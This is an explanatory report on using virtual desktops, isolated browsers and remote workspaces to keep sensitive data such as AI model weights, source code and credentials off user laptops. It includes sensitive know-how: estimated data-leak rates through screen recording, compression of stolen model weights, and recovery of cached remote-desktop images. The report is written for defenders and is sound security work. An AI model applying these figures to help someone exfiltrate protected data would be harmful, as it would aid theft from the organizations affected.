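# Virtual desktops and remote isolation for keeping sensitive data off user machines

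## How a virtual desktop works and what it keeps off the user's machine

Virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI) runs users' desktops on central servers and sends each user a picture of the screen. The user works at a laptop, tablet or other device, called the endpoint, and types and clicks much as on an ordinary computer. The programs run in a data center, and the files stay there.

VDI addresses a problem that arose with portable computers. In their *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) advise organizations to assume that malicious people will get hold of staff laptops and either try to recover data from them or use them to get into the network. An organization can encrypt the device's whole storage, encrypt only the sensitive data, or keep sensitive data off the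 device, as VDI does.

Keeping data on user machines creates risks besides theft. An employee who downloads a spreadsheet to finish it at home may leave one copy in a downloads folder, another in a mail program and a third in a private cloud backup, and nobody can later be sure how many copies exist. Contractors' laptops are even harder to control because the organization doesn't own them. A contract can require the laptops to be well secured, but Souppaya and Scarfone point out that the organization generally can't automatically enforce this, so infected machines may connect to sensitive systems. With VDI, a contractor can edit the spreadsheet without the file being sent to the laptop.

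A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts the link between the laptop and the office, but the word processor and the document both sit on the laptop. Souppaya and Scarfone put virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI) in a different class, in which the software and data sit on a server and the laptop receives rendered screen images. They add that data typically stays on the device "much more temporarily" than with a VPN, so some data may still be on the laptop for a time.

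### The parts of the system

The IRS, whose security rules bind agencies that hold federal tax data, sorts the parts of a VDI system into tiers: the client devices, an access tier that lets people in, the virtual desktops in the data center, and the applications on top. Vendors use their own names for these parts. The table below matches the parts of Azure Virtual Desktop, as described in Microsoft's *Azure Virtual Desktop service architecture and resilience*, with those of Citrix Virtual Apps and Desktops, as described by Citrix.

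| Part | Job | Microsoft's name | Citrix's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client app | Shows the session on the endpoint and picks up typing and clicks | Azure Virtual Desktop client | Citrix Workspace app |
| Web front end | Lists the desktops a user may open and supplies the connection details | Web service | StoreFront |
| Broker | Assigns the user to a session host | Broker service | Delivery Controller |
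| Gateway | Admits connections from outside | Gateway service | Citrix Gateway |
| Agent on the session host | Reports to the broker and helps set up the session | Azure Virtual Desktop agent | Virtual Delivery Agent |
| Display protocol | Carries screen images out and keystrokes back | Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) | Independent Computing Architecture (ICA) |

The session host is the server or virtual machine that runs the user's programs, so it also holds the sensitive data. It is usually a virtual machine, one of several that a program called a hypervisor runs on the same physical server. A single-session host serves one person at a time, while a multi-session host serves many at once, which lets the same hardware support more people but puts their work on one operating system. An organization can also stream less than a whole desktop. Remote browser isolation, for instance, runs only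 a web browser on a server and sends the user its rendered output.

Almost any laptop can serve as an endpoint if it runs the client app, and Citrix has a version that runs in a web browser. A thin client is a minimal device that displays a remote session and stores little or nothing, and a zero client is a thin client with almost no general-purpose software. Usage varies in official guidance, and the IRS counts ordinary laptops and desktops as thin clients.

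Who runs each part also varies. In Azure Virtual Desktop, Microsoft runs the web service, broker and gateway, while the customer builds and maintains the session hosts and manages the user accounts. Other organizations run everything in their own data center, or buy ready-made desktops from a cloud vendor, which is called desktop as a service.

### One session, from sign-in to logout

A contractor at home might use a manufacturer's Azure Virtual Desktop service to edit a design document on the company's file server. Microsoft's *network connectivity* page gives the order of events.

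She first signs in to Microsoft Entra, an identity service, which returns a token, a piece of data that proves she signed in. Her client app presents the token to a subscription service and gets back a list of the desktops and applications she can use, as digitally signed connection files. The app saves these files on the laptop, the first data from the manufacturer's system to be stored there. They contain the information needed to connect to a desktop but none of its contents.

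When she picks a desktop, the app opens an encrypted connection to a nearby gateway. The gateway checks the request and passes it to the broker, which selects a session host and alerts it over a channel the host opened when it started. The host then connects outward to the same gateway, which relays traffic between the host and the laptop. Inside that relayed link, the laptop and the host set up a second layer of encryption using the host's certificate.

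Microsoft calls this method reverse connect. The session host does not listen for incoming remote-desktop connections, so it needs no inbound port open to the internet. The gateway does face the internet, so flaws in gateways are serious. Depending on configuration and network, the laptop and host may instead use a direct path that Microsoft calls RDP Shortpath, which bypasses the gateway. Anyone who relies on the gateway to carry all session traffic has to check which path is in use.

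Citrix reaches the same result with a ticket. *XenDesktop Connection Process and Communication Flow*, which covers the Citrix product under an older name, describes the sequence. The contractor submits her password to the web front end. Once the system has verified it and she has chosen a desktop, her laptop receives a connection file that contains a ticket instead of her password. The laptop passes the ticket to the session host, which exchanges it with the broker for her credentials.

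Now she opens the document. The word processor runs on the session host, which fetches the file from the file server over the internal network and holds it in its own memory. The host draws the window, compresses the image and sends it to the laptop, which decompresses and displays it. When she presses a key, the laptop sends the keystroke to the host, the word processor inserts the letter, and the host sends back an updated piece of the image. Each letter appears only after this round trip, so typing feels sluggish on a slow connection. If she reads four pages of a 300-page document, the laptop receives images of only those four pages.

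A session may continue after the user closes the laptop. Citrix lets users whose connection drops rejoin the same session without launching it again. This is a reason for the IRS to require that users enter credentials before the desktop resumes.

TechTarget's *Building a virtual desktop security strategy for the enterprise* describes two kinds of virtual desktop, which differ in what they keep after logout. A persistent desktop is a virtual machine dedicated to one user, and it keeps that user's settings and data between sessions. A nonpersistent desktop starts each session as a fresh copy of a master template, called the golden image, and the system deletes the copy and everything in it when the session ends. If our contractor has a nonpersistent desktop, she must save her document to the file server or lose it.

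Persistent desktops carry a security risk because anything an attacker plants in one can still be there at the next login. Nonpersistent desktops are less convenient for daily users, and TechTarget suggests that an organization might give persistent desktops to regular employees and nonpersistent ones to temporary workers. Neither type affects what has already reached the laptop.

### What reaches the endpoint and what stays behind

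The US Department of War tells defense contractors that a VDI session should transmit only video, keyboard and mouse data if they want to keep the endpoint outside a security assessment. The regulation behind this advice, available in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), excludes an endpoint if its VDI client allows no processing, storage or transmission of protected information beyond "Keyboard/Video/Mouse".

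The rule belongs to a certification program that is changing. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported in July that the department had put off third-party certifications and kept self-assessments. This changes who checks a contractor's setup, but the test still describes a tight VDI configuration.

The regulation makes an exception for pictures of protected material, even though a picture of a protected drawing still shows the drawing. An endpoint can therefore pass the test while displaying sensitive information all day.

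Many systems let through more than the test allows. Depending on the settings, an endpoint may receive:

- Screen images, always. The session cannot work without them.
- Sound. The strict test leaves no room for it, and the IRS tells agencies to disable multimedia, webcams and microphones where work does not require them.
- Anything that redirection carries. Redirection is a feature that links the endpoint's clipboard, drives, printers or USB devices to the remote session. With drive redirection on, the contractor can drag the design document onto her laptop, where it becomes an ordinary file, and VDI has protected nothing.
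- Leftovers. Some VDI products cache data on the client device, the Department of War warns, and Souppaya and Scarfone note that remote-access data can also end up in an operating system's page file (disk space that serves as overflow memory) or in a browser's cache.

For compliance, the Department of War requires contractors to use server-side settings to disable caching and links to local drives and printers. Settings on the laptop aren't enough because the contractor, or anyone who has broken into her laptop, controls them.

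With redirection and caching disabled, the file stays off her laptop, along with everything in it she hasn't displayed: the other 296 pages, the formulas behind a spreadsheet's figures, the comments and earlier versions. The application's memory and the storage credentials (the keys or passwords the host uses to open the file server) stay on the session host. A thief who takes the switched-off laptop gets, at most, connection files and any fragments of data the client app or operating system left on the disk.

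A virtual desktop doesn't keep her own password off the laptop, because she types it there. If that password were enough to open the desktop, a thief who learned it could log in from anywhere. The Department of War therefore wants a second proof of identity that is separate from the endpoint, such as a hardware token that generates one-time codes.

VDI by itself also doesn't restrict where the session host can send data. If the virtual desktop includes a web browser with unrestricted internet access, the contractor can upload the design document from the data center to a personal account without the file ever touching her laptop. Data leaving a protected environment by any network route is called egress. Streaming the screen prevents data from leaving through the endpoint's disk, but the organization has to block the other routes with firewall rules and similar controls around the session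 host.

### How it differs from an air gap

A locked-down virtual desktop leaves the sensitive system connected to the outside world, although people sometimes talk as if it were cut off. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap, by contrast, as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves only manually, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

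A virtual desktop meets neither part of that definition. A network path connects the contractor's laptop to the session host, and while she works it automatically carries her keystrokes to the host and pictures of the screen back. An attacker on another continent can try to log in to a VDI gateway, but to reach an air-gapped machine, that attacker needs someone to carry something into the room, perhaps unwittingly. But an air gap would prevent the contractor from working from home.

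Encrypting the traffic between a user's machine and a virtual desktop hides it from eavesdroppers but does not separate the two systems, because data still passes between them. The Department of War likewise states that encryption alone does not separate two networks, because separation requires something that prevents data from passing, such as a firewall. A well-configured VDI system allows only screen images and user input to cross, and it relies on software to enforce that limit.

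The connection, however narrow, has to let the user work, and this sets the main limit of the approach. A user can record anything the session shows and use any command it accepts for other purposes, and so can anyone who controls the endpoint. The contractor can copy figures onto paper or photograph the screen. Malicious software on her laptop can save the images as they arrive and log her keystrokes. It can also enter keystrokes of its own, which the session host cannot reliably distinguish from hers. A hardware token does little against this last attack, because the software can wait until she has logged in.

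Security specialists use the term "browse-up" for accessing a more trusted system from a less trusted device, such as a contractor's own laptop. *The Role of VDI for CMMC White Paper* (2025), from ND-ISAC, an information-sharing group for the defense industry, recommends VDI for suppliers and remote staff. It describes the endpoint as merely a conduit for encrypted keyboard, video and mouse traffic, which somewhat understates the harm a compromised endpoint can do. However, the paper also notes that VDI only reduces the consequences of a compromise, so the endpoint still needs its own security controls.

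## Deciding which assets a streamed screen can protect

A streamed screen protects an asset better when the asset is large and a thief needs most of it. A contractor with a phone can photograph a long memo in a few minutes. She could never photograph all the weights of a large AI model (the learned numbers that make it work), because they can fill a terabyte.

A virtual desktop suits AI model weights much better than algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. The research organization RAND (2024) examined how to protect weights. Because weights are files, an organization can keep every copy on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, covers insights, which sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, so nobody can lock them all in one place. Brass-Gershovich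 and colleagues point out that a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation can be enough to give one away.

### Working out how long a leak takes

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

time to leak = useful size ÷ leak rate

The useful size is the amount of data a thief must get for the theft to be worthwhile. The leak rate is the total amount that gets out per day across every route and every person the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on how far language models can compress text, gives the reasoning behind such estimates. It argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack.

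Suppose an insider photographs 200 screens a day, each showing 4,000 characters. At one byte per character, she copies 800 KB a day. A 20 KB research memo needs five photographs. Five megabytes of source code needs 1,250, or about six days' work. A terabyte of weights would need 250 million, which would take her about 3,400 years. These assumptions are rough, but an insider working ten times as fast would still need 340 years to copy the weights.

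Malicious software that records the session on the endpoint is much faster, and it can run around the clock. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) puts high-definition video at 5 Mbit/s, and a busy desktop session might use a similar amount. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about 18.5 days of continuous streaming if every bit carried stolen data.

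That figure is an upper bound, because much of any real stream carries windows, menus and other things the thief doesn't want. In tests on a commercial virtual desktop, *CyberEye* (Wei, 2022) extracted data through displayed images at about 23 kbit/s. The table applies all three rates to the same assets.

| Asset | Phone camera (800 KB a day) | Recording at the measured 23 kbit/s | Recording at the 5 Mbit/s upper bound |
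|---|---|---|---|
| 20 KB research memo | 5 photographs | 7 seconds | Under a tenth of a second |
| 5 MB of source code | About 6 days | About 30 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 TB of weights | About 3,400 years | About 11 years | About 18.5 days |

The estimate of 3,400 years to steal weights through a virtual desktop applies only to a person with a camera, so it shouldn't be quoted as a general figure. The measured rate isn't a safe planning figure either, because it comes from one researcher's demonstration and someone else may do better. A cautious defender would plan for the upper bound and raise it for sessions that use more bandwidth, such as those with several large monitors.

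The number of endpoints and the hours they can be used matter too. A thief who controls one laptop and can use it only eight hours a day would need about 56 days to move a terabyte at the upper bound. With ten laptops streaming around the clock, the same theft would take less than two days.

All these times assume the organization has closed the other routes out. If the session host can still send files to the internet at 1 Gbit/s, a terabyte can leave in a little over two hours.

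A slow leak helps the defender mainly by leaving more time to notice it. In a simple model by Brown and colleagues, the defender has the same chance *p* of catching the thief each day, so the thief's chance of finishing a leak that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. They set *p* at 0.1 percent, assuming attackers would keep their activity low enough to stay hidden. At that rate, a thief would complete an 18.5-day leak 98 percent of the time and an 11-year leak about 2 percent of the time.

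Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not account for a busier thief being easier to spot. This matters a good deal for virtual desktops, because a session that streams at full speed day and night looks nothing like office work. If monitoring raised the daily chance of detection to 5 percent, the thief's chance of completing the 18.5-day leak would fall to about 39 percent.

### How much of the asset the thief needs

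A streamed screen makes it harder to copy a database in bulk but does little to stop someone from looking up a particular person. Our insider with a phone would need 250 days to photograph a database of a million customers with 200 characters on each, or 200 MB in all. But a thief often needs much less than the whole database. She could photograph 4,000 records to sell by the end of her first day, and getting one politician's home address would take a single photograph.

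Documents are harder to protect with a streamed screen because a reader can remember the gist or a key detail. For example, a rival bidder may want only one price from a 300-page proposal.

Whether a streamed screen can protect source code depends on the thief's purpose. Someone who wants to run a copy of the product needs most of the code, while someone hunting for a security flaw may need only one function. Code can also contain passwords and keys that programmers left in by mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an estimate from the earlier RAND report that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub contain such unprotected secrets.

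Credentials are the smallest assets. A 256-bit encryption key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so a thief could copy it from the screen by hand. The damage depends on what the credential gives access to. If it lets the thief log in to the file store directly, the thief can copy files at network speed without using the streamed screen.

Keys therefore shouldn't appear in a session at all. RAND wants organizations to hold them in a key management system, which never stores them in readable form. Programs on the server can then use a key without any user seeing it.

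Weights are unusual because a thief needs so many of them. A single weight means nothing alone, and RAND considers it unclear whether even 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful to anyone, though it warns that this could change. Staff also rarely need to look at the weights, whereas they have to read a memo to use it. RAND notes that most work on a model involves using the weights without free access to read them all.

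### Why the useful size of weights is below their file size

A thief who wants a working model doesn't need an exact copy of the file, and RAND gives two main reasons.

One way to shrink a model's weights is to store them at lower precision. Developers often use 16 bits for each weight, but models still perform decently with 4, which cuts the data to a quarter. The saving is smaller if the organization already stores its weights more compactly.

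The other is that many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which has many specialized parts and uses only some of them for each piece of text. A thief who took some of the parts might still end up with dangerous capabilities. RAND uses 25 percent as its example. A quarter of a one-terabyte model, at a quarter of the original precision, would be only 62.5 GB.

RAND expects people to find ways to reduce the size further, so it advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory, and preferably even less. A tenfold reduction turns the terabyte into 100 GB. The insider with a phone would then need about 340 years, which is still impractical. Recording at the measured rate would take a little over a year, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model. At the upper bound, the leak would take about 44 hours, short enough to finish over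 a weekend while the office is empty.

Brown and colleagues have since tested how far a thief could compress a model if willing to put effort into restoring it afterwards. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. They call this sixteenfold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. Either figure exceeds RAND's minimum discount, and the compression doesn't rely on leaving out any part of the model.

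Brown and colleagues' results for larger models are less clear. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits per weight, and to 48.5 percent at 1.52 bits, though they put much less work into restoring it. They also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and didn't fully test whether the model still worked.

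I'd be wary of planning around the 160-fold figure, but it is useful as a stress test.

Compression would shrink the terabyte to 6.25 GB. The insider with a phone would still need about 21 years, but the upper bound for a recording endpoint would drop to less than three hours. Compression therefore makes the threat from compromised laptops much worse, with little practical effect on the threat from cameras.

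Small models have less protection. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, which could leave in about six hours at the upper bound, even without compression. RAND warns that limiting how fast data can leave may stop being a workable defense if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

### Why insights need a different kind of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, which they describe as the lack of a natural "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. It was among the most important ideas in the field, yet participants in their workshop said something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

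Some larger insights, such as a company's complete system for training a model, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 MB, which the insider could photograph in two and a half days. But a competent rival might not need all of the code if a page of notes explained the main idea.

Stolen insights are also harder to use than stolen weights. Someone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model right away, whereas someone with a training method still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang may have none of these, but it can sell the method to a buyer who has them. The buyer could use it to improve one model after another, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

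A virtual desktop can't stop people from remembering what they read, so the organization has to limit what each person sees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary researcher who selects training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Under stricter rules, she gets only a summary of how the recipe responds to data.

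A virtual desktop would have prevented the download in this story, but the recipe would still have been in the chat channel. The desktop helps more if the organization also uses its central servers to control which files each session can open. Then a compromised laptop exposes only the files its user is allowed to see.

### Matching assets to attackers

RAND's scheme puts insiders and organized criminals in the same class because defending against them takes a similar level of investment, but they threaten a streamed screen in different ways. An insider already has a login and can record the screen with a phone, while a criminal has to break into a laptop first but can then record faster with software.

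A state has more options than either. RAND describes a leading state's standard operation as roughly equal to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. Such a team could recruit an insider, compromise several laptops or attack the servers directly.

The table gives a rough judgment of how much a streamed screen helps in each case, assuming the organization has turned off redirection and caching and blocked other routes out of the session host. "Remote criminal" means someone who controls a user's laptop but hasn't broken into the servers.

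| Asset | Insider | Remote criminal | State attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Some help: bulk copying is slow, but she can photograph chosen records | Some help: copying everything takes time, and monitoring may catch it | Little help if the state wants particular people |
| Documents | Little help for anything she may open | Some help: the thief can reach only what the user's account can open | Little help: one page may be enough |
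| Source code | Some help against a camera, little against recording | Little help: half an hour may be enough for 5 MB | Little help |
| Insights | Little help: she can remember them | Little help once they appear on screen | Little help: a conversation may be enough |
| Credentials | No help once she has seen them; strong help for keys that stay on the server | No help for passwords the user types; strong help for keys that stay on the server | Some help for keys on the server, which becomes the target |
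| Weights | Strong help against a camera, some against recording | Some help, and more if monitoring catches long recordings | Some help: a state can use several laptops or attack the servers |

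## Choosing between a streamed desktop, application, browser and development workspace

Some products sold for keeping data off laptops send the laptop more than a picture of the screen. A choice between products should start with what each one sends to the laptop, because a thief who controls it can copy text far more easily than pictures of text.

An organization can choose among four main designs. It can stream a full desktop, publish a single remote application whose window appears among the laptop's own windows, or run only the web browser remotely. It can also provide a remote development workspace, in which staff use an editor or terminal on their laptops to work on files stored on a server.

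A published application uses the same display protocol as a full desktop, so the endpoint receives the same kind of data, but less of it. The application still runs on a complete computer, the session host. If our contractor's company publishes only a word processor, the program's "Open" window may still list every folder her account can read, so the company has to restrict access to those folders with file permissions.

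### How a display protocol sends a changing screen

A full-HD screen holds about 8.3 MB of uncompressed image data. Sending 30 complete screens a second would take roughly 2 Gbit/s, more than most home connections can carry, so display protocols mainly send the parts that have changed.

Microsoft's *Graphics encoding over the Remote Desktop Protocol* describes how the session host processes each frame. The host first checks each new frame for video, which goes to a video codec (a method of compressing moving pictures). In other frames, it looks for changes, motion and content already in the laptop's cache. It sorts whatever remains into text and images and compresses each with a different codec. Text makes up about 80 percent of the graphics data in an average session. It has its own codec partly because typical H.264 video compression leaves halos around letters, as Microsoft explained when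 it introduced a newer video mode.

The laptop builds the picture from a few kinds of command. Microsoft's *1.3 Overview* describes the protocol's graphics commands, including ones that send a new piece of image, copy a piece the laptop already holds, or fill a rectangle with one color. When the contractor scrolls down a page, the host can tell the laptop to shift the existing picture up, then send only the strip that appears at the bottom. These commands carry pixels, so the laptop doesn't receive the document's letters as text.

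Citrix takes a similar approach. By default, it sends text without loss of detail, compresses photographs as JPEGs and uses a video codec for moving regions. If the server has a graphics processor (GPU), Citrix can also sharpen a moving image to an exact copy once it stops. Crisp text is easier for the user to read, but it also helps anyone recording the session, because text-recognition software makes fewer mistakes on a clean image.

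For 3D design or video editing, Microsoft offers a mode that treats the whole screen as video. It gives a higher frame rate but uses more bandwidth, and it performs worse than the default on screens that are mostly text. A programmer and a mechanical designer may therefore need different settings on the same system.

The choice between a full desktop and a published application can also affect which video codec is available. According to Theyssens in *How to enable HEVC on AVD VDI*, a thread on Microsoft's support site, Azure Virtual Desktop can use HEVC only in full-desktop sessions, and published applications fall back to H.264, which is older and less efficient.

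Remote desktop software can leave images of the remote screen on the user's laptop because it caches them to save bandwidth. Insinuator's *Jigsaw RDPuzzle* (2025), an account by security investigators, describes how Microsoft's classic Remote Desktop Connection program by default keeps these images on disk after a session ends. The program stores them as tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, and a single cache file can reach 100 MB, enough for about 12 full-HD screens.

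The investigators used such tiles in real incidents to see parts of what attackers had on their screens. They reassembled one terminal window well enough to read the web address of a file the attacker had tried to download. The work is slow because the cache doesn't record where on the screen a tile belonged or when it appeared, and sometimes the only recoverable images are scraps of wallpaper. A thief with a stolen laptop would face the same difficulty, but an organization that uses this program should still turn off persistent caching and encrypt the laptop's disk.

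### What an isolated browser sends

Remote browser isolation products use three main methods, and only one of them limits the endpoint to pictures.

Pixel streaming works like a virtual desktop that runs only a browser. AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces Secure Browser* (2026) describes a service that starts a fresh copy of Chrome in Amazon's cloud for each session and wipes it afterwards. The service streams encrypted pixels to the user's own browser, while the web page's code stays in the cloud.

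In a second method, the remote browser works out how the page should look and sends drawing commands, which the local browser turns into pixels. Cloudflare's *Canvas Remoting* and Menlo Security's *The mobile isolation era begins* describe versions of this method. A command to draw text has to specify the letter shapes and their positions, so software on the endpoint can usually recover the words without text recognition.

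In the third method, according to Cloudflare, the remote browser tries to strip out scripts and other dangerous content, then sends the remaining page code to the local browser, which rebuilds the page from it. The endpoint receives the actual text and may also receive parts of the page the user never looks at, such as the 470 rows of a 500-row customer table below the bottom of the screen.

Vendors have good reasons to avoid streaming pixels. Cloudflare says its drawing method cuts bandwidth tenfold for Microsoft Word, and its *Redefining browser isolation security* (2023) criticizes pixel streaming as slow and bandwidth-hungry. Cloudflare sells the alternative, so its claims are worth testing on the buyer's own network.

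A performance feature can change what reaches the endpoint without anyone making a security decision. Many web applications, including Google Sheets, draw their contents on a page element called a canvas. Cloudflare used to send canvas contents as pictures, but with Canvas Remoting, which is on by default, it sends drawing commands instead. This makes scrolling smoother, but the commands are closer to the underlying text than pictures are, and they now reach laptops in organizations that chose the product to keep spreadsheets off those machines.

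Malicious software can still run text recognition on streamed pixels but, as with a virtual desktop, it gets only what the session displays.

### Two opposite uses of browser isolation

Organizations buy browser isolation to protect endpoints from hostile websites and to protect internal data from endpoints. Cloudflare's *Decommissioning your VDI* presents a single product for both, but the two purposes need different settings.

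The US Department of War runs a very large system of the first kind, called Cloud Based Internet Isolation. ExecutiveBiz's *By Light Lands $792M in DISA Cybersecurity Contracts* reported in May 2026 that a $298.1 million follow-on contract would support about 3.2 million users, or roughly $93 per user over the whole contract. DISA, the department's network agency, earlier described the purpose as moving non-essential web browsing off the endpoint and into the cloud. If a staff member opens a malicious page, the attack hits a remote browser instead of a military computer.

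This slightly inconveniences users. The U.S. Army's *New IT initiative promises safer, faster web browsing experience for DoD employees* warned staff at Fort Knox that they would have to authenticate again whenever they cleared their browser cache, and that the system might block sites they needed until they obtained an exception.

The department's system uses Menlo's browser. If it sends drawing commands, as Menlo's mobile product does, that is fine for this purpose because a public web page isn't secret. The same method would be a poor choice for keeping a confidential database off a contractor's laptop.

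For the second job, the remote browser runs close to the internal applications, and the endpoint is the untrusted side. AWS's *ConTe.it Reduces Costs by 50% and Improves User Experience* describes an Italian insurer that moved 300 outsourced customer service agents from virtual desktops to isolated browsers in about three months. Many agents needed only web-based internal applications rather than a full desktop. The company estimated that its costs fell by up to half, though it still had to adapt a few applications to work in the browser.

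Zscaler, another vendor, also reports a 50 percent saving at the legal services firm Consilio, which replaced virtual desktops for outside attorneys using their own devices. Both figures come from companies promoting their products. Neither account shows how much data would leak under either arrangement, so they are stronger evidence that the switch is practical than that it improves security.

The US military has applied the second idea on a larger scale, with a streamed phone instead of a browser. Soldiers open a work phone that runs in the cloud and appears as pixels on their personal device. Hypori, which makes the product, reported 50,000 users in the Army, Army National Guard and Army Reserve. The Department of the Air Force also offers it, and tells staff that the department has no need to seize their phones because no official data is stored on them.

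### Editing remote code from a local editor

Programmers often dislike working through a streamed picture, and a remote development workspace avoids this. The editor's interface runs on the laptop, while the project's files and the programs that build and test it stay on a server. Typing feels immediate because letters appear without waiting for the network.

Visual Studio Code, a code editor from Microsoft, can edit code on a remote server over SSH, an encrypted way of logging in. It installs a companion program on the server and runs commands and extensions there. According to Visual Studio Code's *Remote Development using SSH*, no source code needs to be on the local machine.

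The contractor can build and test the project without copying it all to her laptop, but when she opens a file, the editor has to load its text into the laptop's memory. Malicious software on the laptop can then read that text, including lines she hasn't scrolled to. A terminal exposes text in much the same way, because it receives characters rather than a picture of them.

Some of that text may also reach the laptop's disk. Editors commonly back up unsaved work in case of a crash, and saying that no code "needs" to be on the laptop doesn't guarantee that none will be. A team can test its editor by putting an unusual phrase in a remote file, opening the file, changing it without saving, forcing the editor to quit and then searching the laptop for the phrase. The test is worth repeating after major updates.

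The SSH login is a bigger risk than the open file. Visual Studio Code's *Remote Development Tips and Tricks* has users create the SSH private key on their machines, and recommends a separate key for development servers so that one stolen key doesn't give access to everything. Even then, someone who steals the key to an ordinary SSH account can usually copy any file the account can read. Over a 100 Mbit/s connection, they could copy 5 MB of source code in less than half a second, compared with about half an hour by recording the screen at the rate Wei measured.

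An organization can narrow this gap by blocking file-transfer commands, but anyone who can open a terminal can still display files there and save the output. A remote workspace works well for keeping code from being scattered across laptops, but it is a weak defense against someone who controls one of those laptops.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings in the table are rough judgments for deployments where the organization has turned off redirection and persistent caching. Response time in particular depends on the distance to the server.

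| Design | Data the endpoint receives | Response time | Graphics and multiple monitors | Administrative effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full desktop | Pictures of everything the user displays | Every keystroke makes a round trip | Best of the streamed designs, with GPUs for 3D work | High: whole desktops to patch and support |
| Published application | Pictures of one program | Same as a full desktop | Good for ordinary programs; no HEVC in Azure Virtual Desktop | Medium: fewer programs, but each needs testing |
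| Isolated browser, pixels | Pictures of web pages | Same round trip; may lag on slow links | Fine for forms and documents; test anything in 3D | Low if a vendor runs it |
| Isolated browser, drawing commands or rebuilt pages | Text and layout, possibly including parts off screen | Often smoother on slow links | Canvas Remoting doesn't support 3D | Low if a vendor runs it |
| Local editor with remote workspace | Full text of opened files, and a login that may copy the rest | Typing is immediate; opening files waits for the network | Uses the laptop's own display; remote graphical programs need another tool | Medium: simpler servers, but the laptops need close management |

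### A choice for a 200-person engineering team

Suppose a company that makes industrial robots has 150 software developers, 30 mechanical designers and 20 outside testers. Its control software is its most valuable asset, and the company worries most about criminals breaking into a laptop.

That worry rules out local editors for the developers, because an attacker who compromised a single laptop could copy the code in seconds. Full desktops suit them better than published applications. Both keep the code on the server, but developers switch constantly between an editor, a terminal, a debugger and a browser, and the company would have to publish and test each one separately.

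The developers can keep their remote workspaces if the company installs the editor on the virtual desktop and lets it connect from there to powerful build servers. The text they open and the SSH key then stay on the session host, and the laptop receives only the screen image. The virtual desktops can be modest machines because the builds run on the servers.

The 30 designers also get full desktops, but with GPUs and full-screen video encoding, so the company pays for graphics hardware only where it's needed. The 20 testers use only a web-based bug tracker, so a pixel-streamed browser is enough for them. At AWS's starting price of $7 a month each, that would cost $140 a month.

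This leaves the company with 180 virtual desktops to run and one browser service to buy. Before committing, it should have a dozen developers work this way from home for two weeks, because network delay could make the desktops miserable to use for those furthest from the servers. If most of its code were already public, the company would do better to give developers local editors on well-managed laptops and reserve the virtual desktops for the few who handle the secret parts.

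## Choosing the device that shows the session

An organization also has to decide which devices may open a session, because anyone who controls the device can watch the session and type into it.

*Security architecture anti-patterns*, a 2019 paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists six designs to avoid. The first is "browse-up", in which an administrator manages a system from a device that is less trusted than the system itself. The NCSC treats any device used to browse the web or read outside email as untrusted, which covers most office laptops. A technician is browsing up if she reads her email on a laptop and then uses the same laptop to open a remote desktop to the company's file server.

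Many organizations try to secure administration from untrusted devices with a jump box, an intermediate server that administrators must pass through. NCSC says a jump box doesn't make an untrusted device's actions trustworthy. The server can record commands, but it can't show whether they came from the administrator or from malware on her laptop. NCSC compares this attack to the hijacking of online banking sessions, where malware acts after the customer has logged in. A virtual desktop between a laptop and a file server has the same weakness as a jump box.

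The NCSC was writing about administrators, who can often switch off a system's protections. A contractor who edits design documents can't, so an attacker who hijacks her session does less damage. But the attacker can still open every file her account can read, including ones she has never looked at.

### Starting from the trusted device

NCSC recommends the reverse arrangement, called browse-down. The user starts from a device she has good reason to trust and does anything risky in a virtual machine on that device or on a remote computer. If a malicious attachment takes over the remote computer, the attacker still has to break out of it to reach her sensitive work, whereas in a browse-up design he would already control the laptop she uses for that work.

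The contractor's company could give her a laptop with almost no programs installed. She would use it to open the virtual desktop that holds the design document and, separately, an isolated browser for email and the web. The company would also have to stop her from copying between the two, or the document could leak through the browser.

The European standards body ETSI turned browse-down into a specification for administrators in *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 2* (2025), which rules out low-trust devices for privileged work. It also rules out ordinary company laptops, even well-secured ones, because staff need them for email, chat and browsing. Outside firms that administer a client's systems also need a trusted physical device and can't use a virtual machine instead.

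That seems to conflict with ND-ISAC's advice to use VDI for suppliers and remote staff, but the two bodies have different users in mind. A supplier who can reconfigure servers through a virtual desktop could expose everything on them, whereas one who fills in forms can do only limited harm.

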